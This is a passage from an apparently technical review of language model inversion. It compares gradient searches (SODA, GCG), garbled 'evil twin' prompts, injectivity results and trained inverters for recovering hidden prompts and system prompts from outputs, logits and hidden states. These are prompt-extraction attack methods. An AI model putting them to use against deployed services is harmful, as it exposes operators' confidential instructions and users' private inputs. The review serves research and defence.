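5. Multiply every score by 0.98.
6. Read off the top token at each position and run the model on this real prompt. If the objective is zero, allowing for rounding error, stop and return the prompt.
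7. Every 50 steps, set m and v back to zero. Every 1,500 steps, also replace all the scores with small random numbers.
8. Go back to the second line, for up to 100,000 steps in total.

Lines 3 and 4 are a modified version of Adam, a standard optimizer for training neural networks. The average m smooths out changes in the gradient's direction, and dividing by √v adjusts for the gradient's usual size. A score with small but consistent gradients can therefore move as far as one with large gradients.

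Standard Adam also includes a bias correction, which scales up both averages because they start at zero and are too small at first. SODA omits this correction. Since m catches up faster than √v, the early steps are larger than usual. With a constant gradient, standard Adam would move a score by γ at every step. Without the correction, the first step is 1.4γ, the twelfth is about 3γ, and the fiftieth is still 2.1γ. Resetting m and v to zero makes the steps large again, so SODA keeps taking large steps throughout the search. A reset also erases the average of past gradients, which lets the scores change direction abruptly.

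Skapars and colleagues include the multiplication by 0.98, called decay, to keep the search out of poor local minima. It may do this by weakening tokens that dominate the mixture. At a temperature of 0.05, a token whose score is 1 above all the others has a 99.99% share in a vocabulary of 50,257, so small changes to the other scores have almost no effect. If the gradient no longer favours that token, decay halves its lead in about 34 steps. Its share then falls to about 30%, and other tokens can affect the output again.

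Because line 6 checks the mixture's top tokens, the search can end before the mixture turns into single tokens, which might never happen. The check also keeps the search from stopping at a mixture that matches the target output but has the wrong top tokens. It adds one forward pass per step, so a full run takes 200,000 forward passes and 100,000 backward passes, compared with about 490,000 forward passes for GCG.

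Resetting m and v doesn't always free a stuck search. The search also restarts from a random point every 1,500 steps, so a full run includes up to 67 attempts.

### Which parts matter

Skapars and colleagues tested SODA with and without its main parts on 10,000 prompts of random tokens, 1,000 for each length from one to ten. The target model was TinyStories-33M, and the search was given the prompt's length and the full logits of one output token.

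| Version | Exact recovery (%) |
|---|---|
| Full SODA | 79.5 |
| With bias correction | 45.5 |
| Without resets | 44.2 |
| Without decay | 20.0 |
| Softmax mixtures with standard Adam | 23.4 |
| Direct search over embeddings | 24.6 |

The mixtures alone are no better than a direct search over embeddings. Skapars and colleagues conclude that the mixtures help only because they make the other changes possible. One of these is decay, which shrinks the scores towards zero and so moves the mixture back towards equal shares. Decaying an embedding vector would only move it towards the origin, which has no special meaning.

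SODA's three changes also depend on one another. Without decay, SODA does slightly worse than the version that lacks all three, so large steps and resets seem to hurt when nothing reverses an early mistake. Restoring the bias correction or removing the resets lowers recovery by almost the same amount, perhaps because both make the steps smaller. A higher learning rate might make up some of that loss.

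These results seem to conflict with Qu and colleagues' reason for abandoning softmax mixtures. They tested an earlier softmax method, by Song and Raghunathan, on the activations of Llama-7B. It recovered 0.4% of tokens from activations after four layers and none after eight. They found that the gradient was close to zero for the scores but not for the blended embedding, and proved that this is to be expected. If the entries of the embedding table follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then with high probability

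‖∂L/∂z‖₁ ≤ 4σ‖∂L/∂v‖₂

The left side is the sum of the absolute gradients of all the scores at one position, and the right side is 4σ times the length of the gradient for the blended embedding v. Each score's gradient is tiny because σ is small in practice and the sum covers tens of thousands of scores.

Adam probably explains why SODA can work despite the proven limit on the gradient's size. Adam's steps depend on the ratio of m to √v, so they would be almost the same if every gradient were a thousand times smaller. The proof also doesn't show that the gradient points in the wrong direction. The two tests also used models of different sizes, since TinyStories-33M has four layers and is about 200 times smaller than Llama-7B.

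### Compared with other searches

On the same random prompts, SODA recovered about four times as many as the next-best method in the main comparison.

| Method | What the search changes | Exact recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SODA | Softmax mixtures | 79.5 |
| Prompt Inversion Attack | Embedding vectors, then one token at a time | 19.7 |
| PEZ | Embedding vectors, with gradients from real tokens | 14.1 |
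| GCG | Real tokens | 11.8 |
| ARCA | Real tokens | 10.1 |

GCG put 29.1% of tokens in the right place, compared with 83.8% for SODA. Among the prompts that each method failed to recover, both got only about a fifth of the tokens right. SODA's advantage therefore comes from recovering many more prompts completely, and its failed attempts are rarely close to the original prompt.

Plain embedding search, at 24.6%, beat both PEZ and the Prompt Inversion Attack, even though both include a remedy for its main weakness. This may be because Skapars and colleagues ran embedding search with Adam and the other two with ordinary gradient descent. Wen and colleagues used a variant of Adam for PEZ in their image experiments, so PEZ might do better here with that optimizer.

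The other methods also lack SODA's restarts, so a search that gets stuck early can waste the rest of its budget. Restarting GCG several times within the same budget would make the comparison fairer. But restarts can't explain the whole difference, because SODA still recovered 44.2% of prompts without resets.

All these results depend on having the full logits. When SODA had only the text of 25 output tokens, it recovered 3.6% of the same prompts.

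### Longer prompts and larger models

SODA recovers very short prompts almost every time. It found every two-token prompt in fewer than 1,000 steps. Recovery falls as prompts get longer, at a rate that depends on the target model. The table shows the percentage of random prompts recovered exactly, with the full logits available and settings tuned for each model.

| Target model | Vocabulary | 1 token | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens | 5 tokens |
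|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 50,257 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 98.5 |
| GPT-2 Small | 50,257 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 97.3 | 93.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 98.9 | 92.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 151,936 | 99.9 | 96.2 | 93.2 | 87.2 | 67.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 151,936 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 93.8 | 74.1 | 42.4 |

At seven tokens, SODA recovered 86.7% of prompts from TinyStories-33M but only 2.9% from Qwen-2.5-3B. Recovery on TinyStories-33M also fell steeply for longer prompts. The average across all lengths was 79.5%, so given the results for shorter prompts, recovery at eight to ten tokens can't average much above 40%.

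The number of parameters doesn't predict these differences well. GPT-2 XL has about 18 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small but is about as easy to invert, while Qwen-2.5-0.5B is harder to invert than GPT-2 XL despite being a third of its size. Skapars and colleagues consider vocabulary size a better predictor. Qwen's vocabulary is three times as large as GPT-2's, so it allows about 2,300 times as many seven-token prompts. But vocabulary size can't explain why Qwen-2.5-3B is harder to invert than Qwen-2.5-0.5B at four and five tokens, because both models use the same vocabulary.

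More steps would probably help with longer prompts. Skapars and colleagues found that the number of steps SODA needs grows exponentially with the prompt's length, and some nine- and ten-token prompts took thousands of steps before the search made any progress. They gave every model the same number of steps, and each step takes more computation on a larger model.

SODA recovers the first and last tokens of a prompt more often than those between them, and Skapars and colleagues report the same pattern in other optimization methods. The last token probably has the strongest influence on the next-token logits, but they have no clear explanation for why the first token is also easier to recover.

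### Ordinary text

Prompts made of random tokens are hard to recover, and people rarely type them. In the tests of the fluency penalty, SODA recovered Reddit comments more often than random prompts, and children's stories most often. Skapars and colleagues suspect that the logits retain more information about text that resembles the model's training data.

In a separate search, Skapars and colleagues ran SODA from 100 starting points in parallel and recovered some longer prompts exactly. The longest was a 17-token story fragment, *"Do you want to play with me?" Lucy looked at Buzzy and said, "*. The longest Reddit examples had 13 tokens, including *I'm sitting in the smoking bar and just realized I have a*. The paper lists these as examples of successes, so they don't show how often SODA recovers prompts of this length.

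### Finding any prompt that works

Relaxation can handle much longer prompts when the goal is only to reproduce an output. In *Language Model Inversion through End-to-End Differentiation*, Denamganaï and Subr (2026) searched for prompts of 10 and 80 tokens that would make a model write a chosen 20-token text. The model had written these target texts without a prompt, so there were no original prompts to recover. Denamganaï and Subr selected the tokens in each text to have a given average rank, from the most likely token at each step to about the twenty-first most likely, and less likely tokens made the text stranger.

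Their method also gives every token a score at every position, but adds random noise before applying the softmax:

wⱼ = exp((zⱼ + gⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp((zₖ + gₖ)/τ)

The noise gⱼ comes from the Gumbel distribution because, with this noise, the formula amounts to drawing one token at random according to the scores when the temperature is very low. Each step therefore tests a softened version of a random prompt. A low temperature makes the mixtures more like real prompts but usually makes the gradients noisier, while a high temperature does the opposite. Denamganaï and Subr used gradient descent to adjust a separate temperature for each position along with the scores. When they fixed the temperature instead, the method did far worse.

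They measured success by running the model on the finished prompt with greedy decoding and finding the longest sequence of tokens that appeared in the same order in both the output and the target, with gaps allowed. With 80-token prompts and 2,048 steps, the match was perfect or nearly perfect, depending on the model. With 10-token prompts, 24 of 25 examples reproduced the whole target text on the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3-3B, but only 2 of 25 did on the 135-million-parameter SmolLM2-135M.

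SODA did worse in this test, especially on the stranger texts. Denamganaï and Subr ran it for at most 2,048 steps because they saw no improvement after 200, and they used the same settings for both models, whereas Skapars and colleagues tune SODA for each model. SODA was also built to recover the original prompt, while this test accepted any prompt that worked. Increasing the prompt length from 10 tokens to 80 makes the test's goal easier because there are more ways to succeed, but it makes recovering the original harder because there are 70 more tokens to get right.

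Denamganaï and Subr argue that researchers shouldn't grade a recovered prompt against the original, because doing so would count a different prompt that produces the same output as a failure. That suits a developer in TriviaLLM's position, but not someone who wants to know what a user typed. The prompts in their examples are nothing like what a user would type. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is per token, and a model that assigned equal probability to 50,000 tokens at every step would give any text a perplexity of 50,000. The ten-token prompts had perplexities between about 148,000 and 31 million.

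The difference in goals may also explain why the studies disagree about model size. Denamganaï and Subr found the larger of their two models easier to invert, while Skapars and colleagues found the larger Qwen model harder once prompts reached four tokens. More strings may steer a larger model towards a given text, which would help a search for any working prompt without making the original easier to find.

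## Whether a matching output identifies the original prompt

The genetic algorithm recovered no prompt exactly. It failed in two ways that can affect any search. A search may stop before it finds the best-scoring candidate, or that candidate may not be the original prompt.

In tests, researchers know the original prompt, so when the search returns a different one, they can score both to find out why. If the original scores better, the search stopped too early. If the recovered prompt scores as well or better, the score can't be used to identify the original. Someone trying to recover a real hidden prompt can't make this comparison and has to judge the result by its score alone.

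### Evil twins

Melamed and colleagues call a prompt an "evil twin" if people can't read it but it makes a model behave much as the original prompt does. One of their hidden prompts was *Offer an opinion on the problems that could arise from using AI.* Given 100 texts generated from it, GPT-4 guessed *What are some issues that might be caused by the use of AI?* Most people would consider this nearly the same request, but its KL divergence from the original was 14.0 nats. GCG found a string ending in *vil causedə To use zou AI* with a divergence of only 4.3 nats.

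GPT-4's guess may have scored badly because it omits the request for an opinion, which could change how the target model begins its answers. Whatever the cause, a search that ranks candidates by likelihood will keep the garbled string and drop the readable one.

The evil twin still scores worse than the original prompt, whose divergence from itself is zero, so in that sense the search stopped too early. But a search progresses by comparing wrong prompts with each other, and the one that scores better is often worded less like the original. The score can therefore lead the search away from readable text long before the search gets close to the original.

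Evil twins often work on models other than the one they were found on, so trying a gibberish prompt on another model may not expose it as an evil twin. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 evil twins found on Vicuna-7B to 14 models, including Vicuna-7B itself. GPT-4 then rated, from 1 to 3, how well each reply answered the original prompt. Of each model's 100 replies, 71 got the top rating for Vicuna-7B, 75 for Gemini Pro and 62 for GPT-4. Only Claude 3 Haiku, at 36, fell below half.

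This is a loose test, because a reply can answer the original prompt without resembling the replies that prompt would produce. GCG started from GPT-4's guesses, and many of its results kept readable phrases such as *data model for a driver*. The comparison doesn't include ratings for the guesses themselves, so it doesn't show how much the garbled parts contributed.

A stricter experiment measured divergence across seven sizes of Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data in the same order. GCG started from arbitrary tokens instead of a readable guess at the prompt. Evil twins found on the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, had an average divergence of 13.3 nats on that model and 28.5 nats on the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Those found on the larger model averaged 19.7 nats on that model and 18.0 nats on the smallest. Testing a candidate on a larger model might therefore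 expose an evil twin, but testing it on a smaller one probably won't. Both tests require outputs that the hidden prompt produced on the second model, which few searchers have.

### What makes a garbled prompt work

*Evil twins are not that evil*, by Rakotonirina and colleagues, examines what the individual tokens in such prompts do. They took Wikipedia passages of 35 to 80 words, counting punctuation marks as words, and had Pythia-6.9B continue each one under greedy decoding. They used GCG to look for a ten-token prompt that produced exactly the same continuation. They analysed 208 successes and repeated the main experiments on five other models, with similar results.

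All 208 prompts would score perfectly on the greedy-decoding gap, but none matches its original passage. The original passages averaged 39 tokens, about four times the length of the prompts that GCG found. The continuations averaged only eight tokens, so many prompts could produce the same one.

To estimate how many prompts produce the same continuation, Rakotonirina and colleagues first deleted the tokens that made no difference. They then replaced each remaining token in turn with each of the 10,000 most common tokens. On average, 303 replacements per token left the continuation unchanged, though the number varied greatly and the median was only 15. The shortened prompts averaged about eight tokens, so the average prompt had more than 2,000 variants that differed from it in one token and produced the same text.

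The remaining tokens differ in how easily they can be replaced. The last one almost always has to stay the same, and it usually forms a natural pair with the first word of the continuation. Some earlier tokens are keywords, which have few substitutes, most of them related in meaning. For example, *Iran* can replace *Tehran*. Others are fillers, which can't be removed but can be replaced by dozens or hundreds of unrelated tokens.

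Melamed and colleagues had reached a different conclusion using a simpler test. They replaced tokens with a marker for unknown text, which disturbed evil twins more than ordinary prompts and suggested that even the strange tokens mattered. The larger set of replacements shows that many tokens matter only because some token has to fill their position.

The keywords seem useful to a searcher who wants to know what the original prompt contained. Four of the researchers marked the tokens they considered important while looking at the continuation. Those tokens had a median of 2 substitutes, compared with 15 for the tokens they considered replaceable, so people can identify which words are hard to replace.

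But the recognizable words in a garbled prompt may come from the output, not the original prompt. For the continuation *attack the body's own tissues*, the garbled prompt contained *autoimmune* and *antibodies*, and the original passage mentioned an autoimmune reaction. For *parents are going through a divorce*, the garbled prompt contained *parental*, *depressive* and *teen*, while the original ended in *try to lead her through life as her*. In the second case, *parental* only repeats information already in the output.

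Ordinary prompts also contain many tokens that don't affect a short continuation. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete, on average, about 24 of 39 tokens from the original passages without changing the continuation. No score that depends only on the continuation can distinguish the full passage from the shortened one.

### Different hidden states, same text

These results seem to conflict with the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues that the function from prompts to last-token hidden states is almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts lead to different hidden states. The theorem applies to every prompt that fits in the model's context window and holds after any finite number of training steps. It requires the model's internal functions to be smooth, as they are in all 18 model families they surveyed.

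There is no conflict because the theorem applies to hidden states, while the text shows only the token chosen at each step. Choosing a token discards nearly all the information that distinguished the prompts.

GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion two-token prompts but only 50,257 different first tokens of output. Under greedy decoding, each prompt leads to exactly one first token, so an average of about 50,000 two-token prompts lead to each token. A match is even weaker evidence under sampling, because the softmax gives every token a probability above zero. Any prompt could therefore produce any text, unless the program cuts off unlikely tokens before sampling.

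Nikolaou and colleagues created 10,000 prompts, each beginning with a different 50-token extract from Wikipedia and ending with *Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy*. All three models they tested predicted *dog* as the next token for every prompt, but the hidden states were still clearly different. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two most similar final-layer states were 6.2 units apart, while the threshold for calling two states identical was one millionth of a unit. Someone could therefore in principle identify the right extract from the hidden state, but not from the word *dog* alone.

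They also looked for exceptions among the prompts that seemed most likely to produce them. They took the ten prompts with the most similar hidden states, added every token in the vocabulary to each, one at a time, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model without finding two identical states. The closest pairs in their collection were pieces of code that differed only in blank lines at the end.

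Rounding can break the guarantee, since it maps nearby numbers to the same value. Nikolaou and colleagues found no identical hidden states after rounding models' weights to 4 bits. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) tested rounding the activations instead, and found no identical states at 8 bits but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. A hidden state from a heavily compressed model may therefore fit more than one prompt.

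### Evidence from thousands of texts

A large collection of texts reveals much more about the model's probabilities than a single text does. If a prompt gives *egg* a 30% chance of being the first word, about 30% of its outputs will begin with *egg*. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) prove in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that with unlimited texts, likelihood identifies the original prompt.

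The proof uses the link between likelihood and KL divergence. The candidate with the lowest average loss also has the lowest divergence from the original, and the original's divergence from itself is zero. Hu and colleagues extend the injectivity theorem from hidden states to output probabilities, so every other prompt almost surely has a divergence above zero and therefore a higher loss than the original.

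They then tested whether searches could find that lowest point. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a system prompt that told it to love an animal, asked it to continue sequences of numbers, and collected 10,000 replies. Each search used these requests and replies to look for the system prompt. The table gives averages over four animals, with five runs of each search per animal. The loss is measured on 500 replies that the search had not used.

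| System prompt | Loss | Model names the animal as its favourite (%) | Recovered prompts that name the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.410 | 98 | – |
| None | 0.523 | 4 | – |
| Proposed by GPT-5.4-mini | 0.551 | 9 | 0 of 20 |
| Found by GCG | 0.470 | 7 | 0 of 20 |
| Found by GBDA | 0.452 | 9 | 0 of 20 |
| Found by SALVE | 0.437 | 88 | 18 of 20 |

Every search ended with a higher loss, on average, than the original prompt, so they all stopped too early. GPT-5.4-mini proposed prompts over many rounds and did worse than no system prompt, perhaps because the numbers contain no readable hint of an animal.

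GCG and GBDA (an earlier search over noisy mixtures of tokens) both clearly reduced the loss. GBDA closed 63% of the gap between the loss with no system prompt and the loss with the original one. But its prompts were gibberish and barely changed the model's favourite animal. They had captured something about how the model writes numbers, but not the instruction behind it.

SALVE, Hu and colleagues' own method, uses gradient descent to find 128 vectors that make the numbers more probable. It puts these vectors where the system prompt would go and asks the model to repeat its system prompt. The model answers in ordinary sentences, and SALVE builds up the prompt sentence by sentence, keeping the versions with the lowest loss. In one case, SALVE recovered the instruction but not the wording. The original prompt began *You love cats.* and the recovered one began *You are a highly enthusiastic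 and knowledgeable assistant with a profound love for cats*.

### How often a perfect match is wrong

Most people trying to recover a prompt have only one output rather than 10,000. Skapars and colleagues measured how reliably a perfect match to one output identifies the original prompt. They ran SODA, their gradient search over token mixtures, against TinyStories-33M for up to 1,000 steps on each of 3,000 random prompts of one to three tokens. They varied the length of the output and the number of logits the search could use at each position. When the search had only the text, they assumed greedy decoding.

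A false match is a prompt that has zero loss but isn't the original. The false-match column gives the share of zero-loss results that were wrong, and the other columns give the share of prompts that SODA recovered exactly.

| Output tokens | False matches, text only (%) | Recovered, text only (%) | Recovered, top logit (%) | Recovered, top five logits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 19.5 |
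| 5 | 78.6 | 5.7 | 11.6 | 47.1 |
| 10 | 48.8 | 9.1 | 26.1 | 66.7 |
| 25 | 15.0 | 14.8 | 43.8 | 85.7 |
| 50 | 0.0 | 16.5 | 60.6 | 88.1 |
| 100 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 69.0 | 87.5 |

The figures imply that, with one token of text, the search reached a loss of zero for roughly 39% of the prompts, but almost none of these matches was the original prompt. SODA stops at the first match, so a false match ends the search before it can find the original.

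With 50 output tokens, every match SODA found was the original prompt, but it found a match for only 16.5% of the prompts. Recovery fails on short outputs because too many prompts fit them, and on long outputs because so few fit that the search usually doesn't find any. Doubling the output to 100 tokens made almost no difference to recovery.

Logits help with both problems. Many prompts make *egg* the most likely next token, but few give it a probability of exactly 0.41372. When SODA used only the top logit at each position, 78.6% of its matches were false for one-token outputs, and none were false for longer outputs. When it used the top two or more logits, it produced no false matches at any output length.

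Extra logits improved recovery more than extra text did. At 25 output tokens, adding the top five logits raised recovery from 14.8% to 85.7%. The top 100 logits (0.2% of the vocabulary) from a single output token were enough to recover 91.8% of the prompts.

The absence of false matches for long texts is limited evidence that a match identifies the original prompt. None of the roughly 495 matches for 50-token texts was false, but that is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.6%. The larger problem is that longer prompts may allow many more false matches. There are about 10¹⁴ possible prompts of up to three tokens and about 10⁴⁷ of ten tokens, so if the same fraction of each fits a given text, there are about 10³³ times as many false matches among the ten-token prompts. Denamganaï and Subr found 80-token prompts for 20-token texts, which suggests that false matches are easy to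 find when the prompt is long.

### What a searcher can conclude from the score

A loss of zero on the full logits is close to proof that the prompt is the original. Skapars and colleagues report no false matches on full logits, including in their main test of random prompts of up to ten tokens. They also ran SODA with every combination of true and assumed prompt lengths from one to five tokens. It found matches only when the assumed length was correct, so wrong guesses about length produced no false matches.

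Because computers round their calculations, the searcher also has to decide how small a loss counts as zero. In a related task, Słowikowski and Majewski recovered ten-token prompts from GPT-2's hidden states at every position. The total loss was around 10⁻¹¹ for correct prompts and about ten orders of magnitude higher for wrong ones. Log probabilities from a commercial service may not separate correct prompts from wrong ones as clearly.

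A loss of zero on text alone proves that the model can produce the text from that prompt, which answers part of what TriviaLLM's developer wants to know, but it is much weaker evidence that the prompt is the one the user wrote. The strength of that evidence depends on how long the output is and how many prompts are plausible. A match on a one-word answer is almost no evidence. A match on a 50-token answer is strong evidence if the prompt can't have had more than three tokens, but such cases are rare.

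A prompt with a low but nonzero loss may still be worded very differently from the original, and SODA's failed attempts were rarely close. When the loss is based on likelihood, the searcher doesn't know what score the original prompt would get, so a low loss shows only that the prompt produces outputs like the observed ones. Such a prompt may be good enough for someone who wants more outputs of the same kind.

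Checking a recovered prompt on outputs that the search didn't use can reveal that it fits only one sample. But this check wouldn't have ruled out the gibberish prompts in Hu and colleagues' experiment, because they also did better than no system prompt on new sequences of numbers. Asking the model about animals did rule them out. A searcher who has the model's replies to several kinds of request under the hidden prompt can run a similar check by searching with one kind and testing the result on the others.

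A failed search is the hardest result to interpret because the original prompt may have a different length than the search assumed, the search may have missed it, or the target model may never have produced the text. Skapars and colleagues suggest using the search's past success rate to choose between these explanations. With full logits, SODA finds about 90% of random four-token prompts within 1,000 steps. They argue that if it finds nothing, one can be 90% confident that any prompt that produced the output isn't four tokens long.

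That conclusion doesn't follow from the success rate alone, because it also depends on how likely a four-token prompt was before the search. If the chance was 50%, a failed search lowers it to 9%, which agrees well with the reported figure. If other evidence had already raised the chance to 90%, a failed search lowers it only to 47%. Failure after a longer search is stronger evidence. SODA finds 99.4% of four-token prompts within 100,000 steps, so a failure at that point lowers the chance from 90% to about 5%.

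For longer prompts, a failed search is weak evidence. SODA finds only 13.6% of random ten-token prompts on TinyStories-33M in 100,000 steps, so failure lowers a 50% chance only to 46%. On Qwen-2.5-3B it found none of 1,000 such prompts, and a search that always fails provides no evidence by failing. TriviaLLM's developer has only text to work from, and SODA finds fewer than a fifth of even very short prompts from text in 1,000 steps, so a failed search wouldn't show that User58 had invented the insult.

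## Cost and accuracy compared with trained inverters

Training an inverter is rarely worthwhile for a single hidden prompt, but it becomes more efficient than search as the number of prompts grows, because search must be run separately for each one. The number of prompts needed to justify training depends on whether the scarcest resource is calls to the target model, tokens or computing time. The few direct comparisons give conflicting results on whether search or training is more accurate.

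### What the inverters need

The inverter output2prompt uses only a model's text outputs. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, trained it on 30,000 prompts with 64 sampled outputs each. It normally also uses 64 outputs to recover a prompt, but it can work with fewer. With two outputs, its guesses had a higher cosine similarity to the original prompts than those of Morris and colleagues' inverter, which uses the logits of one output token. Increasing the number of outputs from 64 to 256 raised BLEU only from 56.8 to 57.7.

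Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, use the log probabilities of many output tokens in a row. The amount of data had been an obstacle, since GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, has 100,277 probabilities per output token. Their inverter, PILS, needs only a fraction of them because

log P(i) − log P(r) = (wᵢ − wᵣ) · h

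Here h is the model's hidden state, wᵢ is the list of numbers that turns h into the logit of token i, and r is any fixed reference token. The softmax divides both probabilities by the same sum, so the sum cancels out. Each difference in log-probability gives a linear equation in h. If h consisted of two numbers, two independent differences would determine it, and the remaining probabilities would add no information. The searcher doesn't need to know the w's, because the inverter can learn to work with a fixed linear transformation of h.

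For GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 4,600 probabilities per output token should be enough. Extracting each one through a logit bias takes ten queries, which adds up to about 46,000 queries per token and 1.5 million for 32 tokens. PILS is therefore practical mainly for people who can get the log probabilities directly.

*An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Inv2A, an inverter that reuses the target model. A trained encoder turns an output into vectors, and the unchanged target model generates the prompt from them. Inv2A requires the target model's weights, but it matched output2prompt with 20% to 30% of the training data.

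*PTP* trains its inverter to generate text backwards. The target model first generates a 256-token text from each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The inverter then trains on the reversed texts, learning to predict the token that came before in the original. After further training on 400 real prompts and their responses, it can continue a reversed response until it reaches the beginning of the prompt.

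| Inverter | Access to the target model | Outputs for training | GPU time for training | Needed for each recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| output2prompt | Text | 1.92 million | 4 hours | Up to 64 outputs |
| PILS | Log probabilities | 2 million | About 670 hours | Log probabilities for up to 64 output tokens |
| Inv2A | Weights | 60,000 per collection of prompts | 24 hours | One output |
| PTP | Text | About 150,000 per training pass | 1 hour per pass to generate the texts | One output |

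The GPU times add up the hours of all the processors involved. They are only roughly comparable because the studies used different processors.

### Break-even in queries

Training output2prompt takes 1.92 million queries, as many as about 8,350 searches with Li and Klabjan's Reverse Prompt Engineering, which uses 230 queries per prompt. The trained inverter still needs 64 outputs for each prompt it recovers, 166 fewer queries than a search, so it uses fewer queries overall only after about 11,600 prompts.

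For system prompts, the break-even point is much lower. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate version of output2prompt for these, using four ordinary requests, such as one for 16 example user questions. Each reply contains 16 short items, so four queries yield 64 outputs. Training on 25,000 system prompts took 100,000 queries, and each recovery takes four more. After about 440 prompts, this version has used fewer queries in total than Reverse Prompt Engineering.

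These figures count all queries equally, but most of the search's don't have to go to the target model. Only about 30 test a candidate: five first guesses, then five rewrites in each of five rounds. The other 200 or so go to the proposer, which can be any capable model.

This distinction matters if the target model is expensive or rate-limited. Counting only calls to the target model, the search needs about 30 per prompt, while output2prompt needs 64 even after training, so the inverter never breaks even. If both methods work from the same five existing outputs, the inverter breaks even after 64,000 prompts.

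All 64 outputs must come from the hidden prompt, so the searcher needs a service that will keep running it. Someone who finds a single text online can't get the other 63. The search's test queries don't need such a service because they contain the searcher's own candidates.

### Break-even in tokens and money

Services usually charge by the token, and the queries in a search are long because the proposer has to reread the observed outputs repeatedly. One recovery with Reverse Prompt Engineering takes about 100,000 input tokens and 30,000 output tokens, or about 565 tokens per query. Output2prompt's training outputs have at most 64 tokens each and at most 123 million in total. Counting only output tokens, training costs at most as much as about 4,100 searches, half the number obtained by counting queries.

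The price of one search in dollars is

0.1 × (price per million input tokens) + 0.03 × (price per million output tokens)

At illustrative prices of $1 for input and $5 for output, a search costs 25 cents. Generating output2prompt's training outputs at the same prices would cost about $614, excluding the cost of the training prompts, and the 64 outputs needed for each recovery would cost another 2 cents. The inverter would be cheaper after about 2,700 prompts. This number depends only on the ratio between the input and output prices.

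PTP needs about 150,000 queries for each training pass, which is about the number that 650 searches use. It generates new texts on every pass, so ten passes would use about as many queries as 6,500 searches.

Using an existing inverter avoids the work of training one, but it may not suit the target model. Zhang and colleagues trained output2prompt on outputs from Llama 2 Chat and tested it on other models without further training. It recovered 21.1% of test prompts exactly from Llama 2 Chat, 9.0% from GPT-3.5 and 6.1% from Gemma 2B. PILS transfers less well. The version trained on Llama 2 Chat had a token F1 of 37.7 on outputs from Mistral 7B Instruct, compared with 61.0 for output2prompt. Nazir and colleagues suspect that PILS learns details of one model's probabilities that don't carry over to another's.

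### Computing time for gradient search

SODA, the gradient search over mixtures of tokens, runs on the searcher's own copy of the target model, so it mainly requires GPU time. Skapars and colleagues report that 1,000 steps on a seven-token prompt take about 12 seconds on TinyStories-33M and 30 seconds on GPT-2 Small. A full run of 100,000 steps on Qwen-2.5-3B took up to 24.7 minutes per prompt.

The last figure works out to 15 seconds per 1,000 steps, which is faster than the GPT-2 Small runs even though the Qwen model is about 35 times as large. The researchers used a more powerful GPU for the Qwen runs and may have processed several prompts at once, so these figures are a poor guide to how running time grows with model size.

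A searcher who doesn't know the prompt's length may need a separate run for each possible length. For prompts of one to ten tokens, that could mean ten runs, or about four hours on the Qwen model. With full logits, wrong lengths produce no false matches, so it makes sense to try every length briefly before trying any for long. On TinyStories-33M, 1,000 steps at each of ten lengths would take about two minutes.

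Training PILS took a week on four GPUs of the type Skapars and colleagues used for the Qwen runs. That is enough GPU time for about 1,600 full SODA runs, or 160 prompts if each had to be tried at ten lengths. PILS could therefore use less GPU time in total for a few hundred prompts, even though it takes the most GPU time to train of these inverters. The comparison favours SODA in one respect, because PILS inverted a model with 7 billion parameters and SODA one with 3 billion.

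### Results from text alone

Li and Klabjan report that Reverse Prompt Engineering's cosine similarity, averaged over their three sets of 100 prompts, was 5.1% higher than output2prompt's on outputs from Llama 2 Chat and 9.5% higher on outputs from GPT-3.5. Output2prompt was trained on Llama outputs, which probably explains why it did worse on GPT-3.5.

They also tested the version of output2prompt made for system prompts, using their set of role-playing instructions. When the inverter had the same five outputs as the search, the search led by 11.7%, measured with one of OpenAI's embedding models. When the inverter had all 64 of its outputs, the lead fell to 8.1%. Measured with an older OpenAI embedding model, it was only 2.3%.

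*PTP* reports the opposite result from its test on ShareGPT prompts, which also included output2prompt.

| Method | BLEU of prompt | Cosine similarity of prompt | Cosine similarity of reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTP | 63.1 | 86.1 | 88.1 |
| output2prompt, with extra training on ShareGPT | 40.6 | 89.4 | 86.2 |
| output2prompt, without it | 34.3 | 87.7 | 83.8 |
| Reverse Prompt Engineering | 2.4 | 65.3 | 88.8 |

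The first two inverters in the table had an advantage because they had trained on 400 other prompts from ShareGPT. But output2prompt was far ahead of the search even without that training, so the ShareGPT prompts can't be the main reason for the gap. Both versions of output2prompt had also trained on outputs from the target model, Qwen3-0.6B.

Prompt length may explain more. *PTP* used prompts of about 25 to 30 tokens, which suits a small inverter. When Zhang and colleagues ran output2prompt on their own selection of ShareGPT prompts, without extra training, its BLEU was 2.5, compared with 34.3 for the same inverter design in the other test. Because these scores differ so much, neither study shows how search and training compare in general.

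In the last column, the search's prompts produced replies about as similar to the original replies as PTP's prompts did, although the search's prompts were worded much less like the original prompts. Someone who only wanted similar replies would have had little reason to train an inverter for these prompts.

### How much of the lead comes from the larger model

In Li and Klabjan's comparison, the search also uses GPT-3.5 to propose prompts, while the inverter has 222 million parameters. GPT-3.5 was trained on far more text, so the search might do better because GPT-3.5 is better at guessing, even if testing and revising the guesses contribute little.

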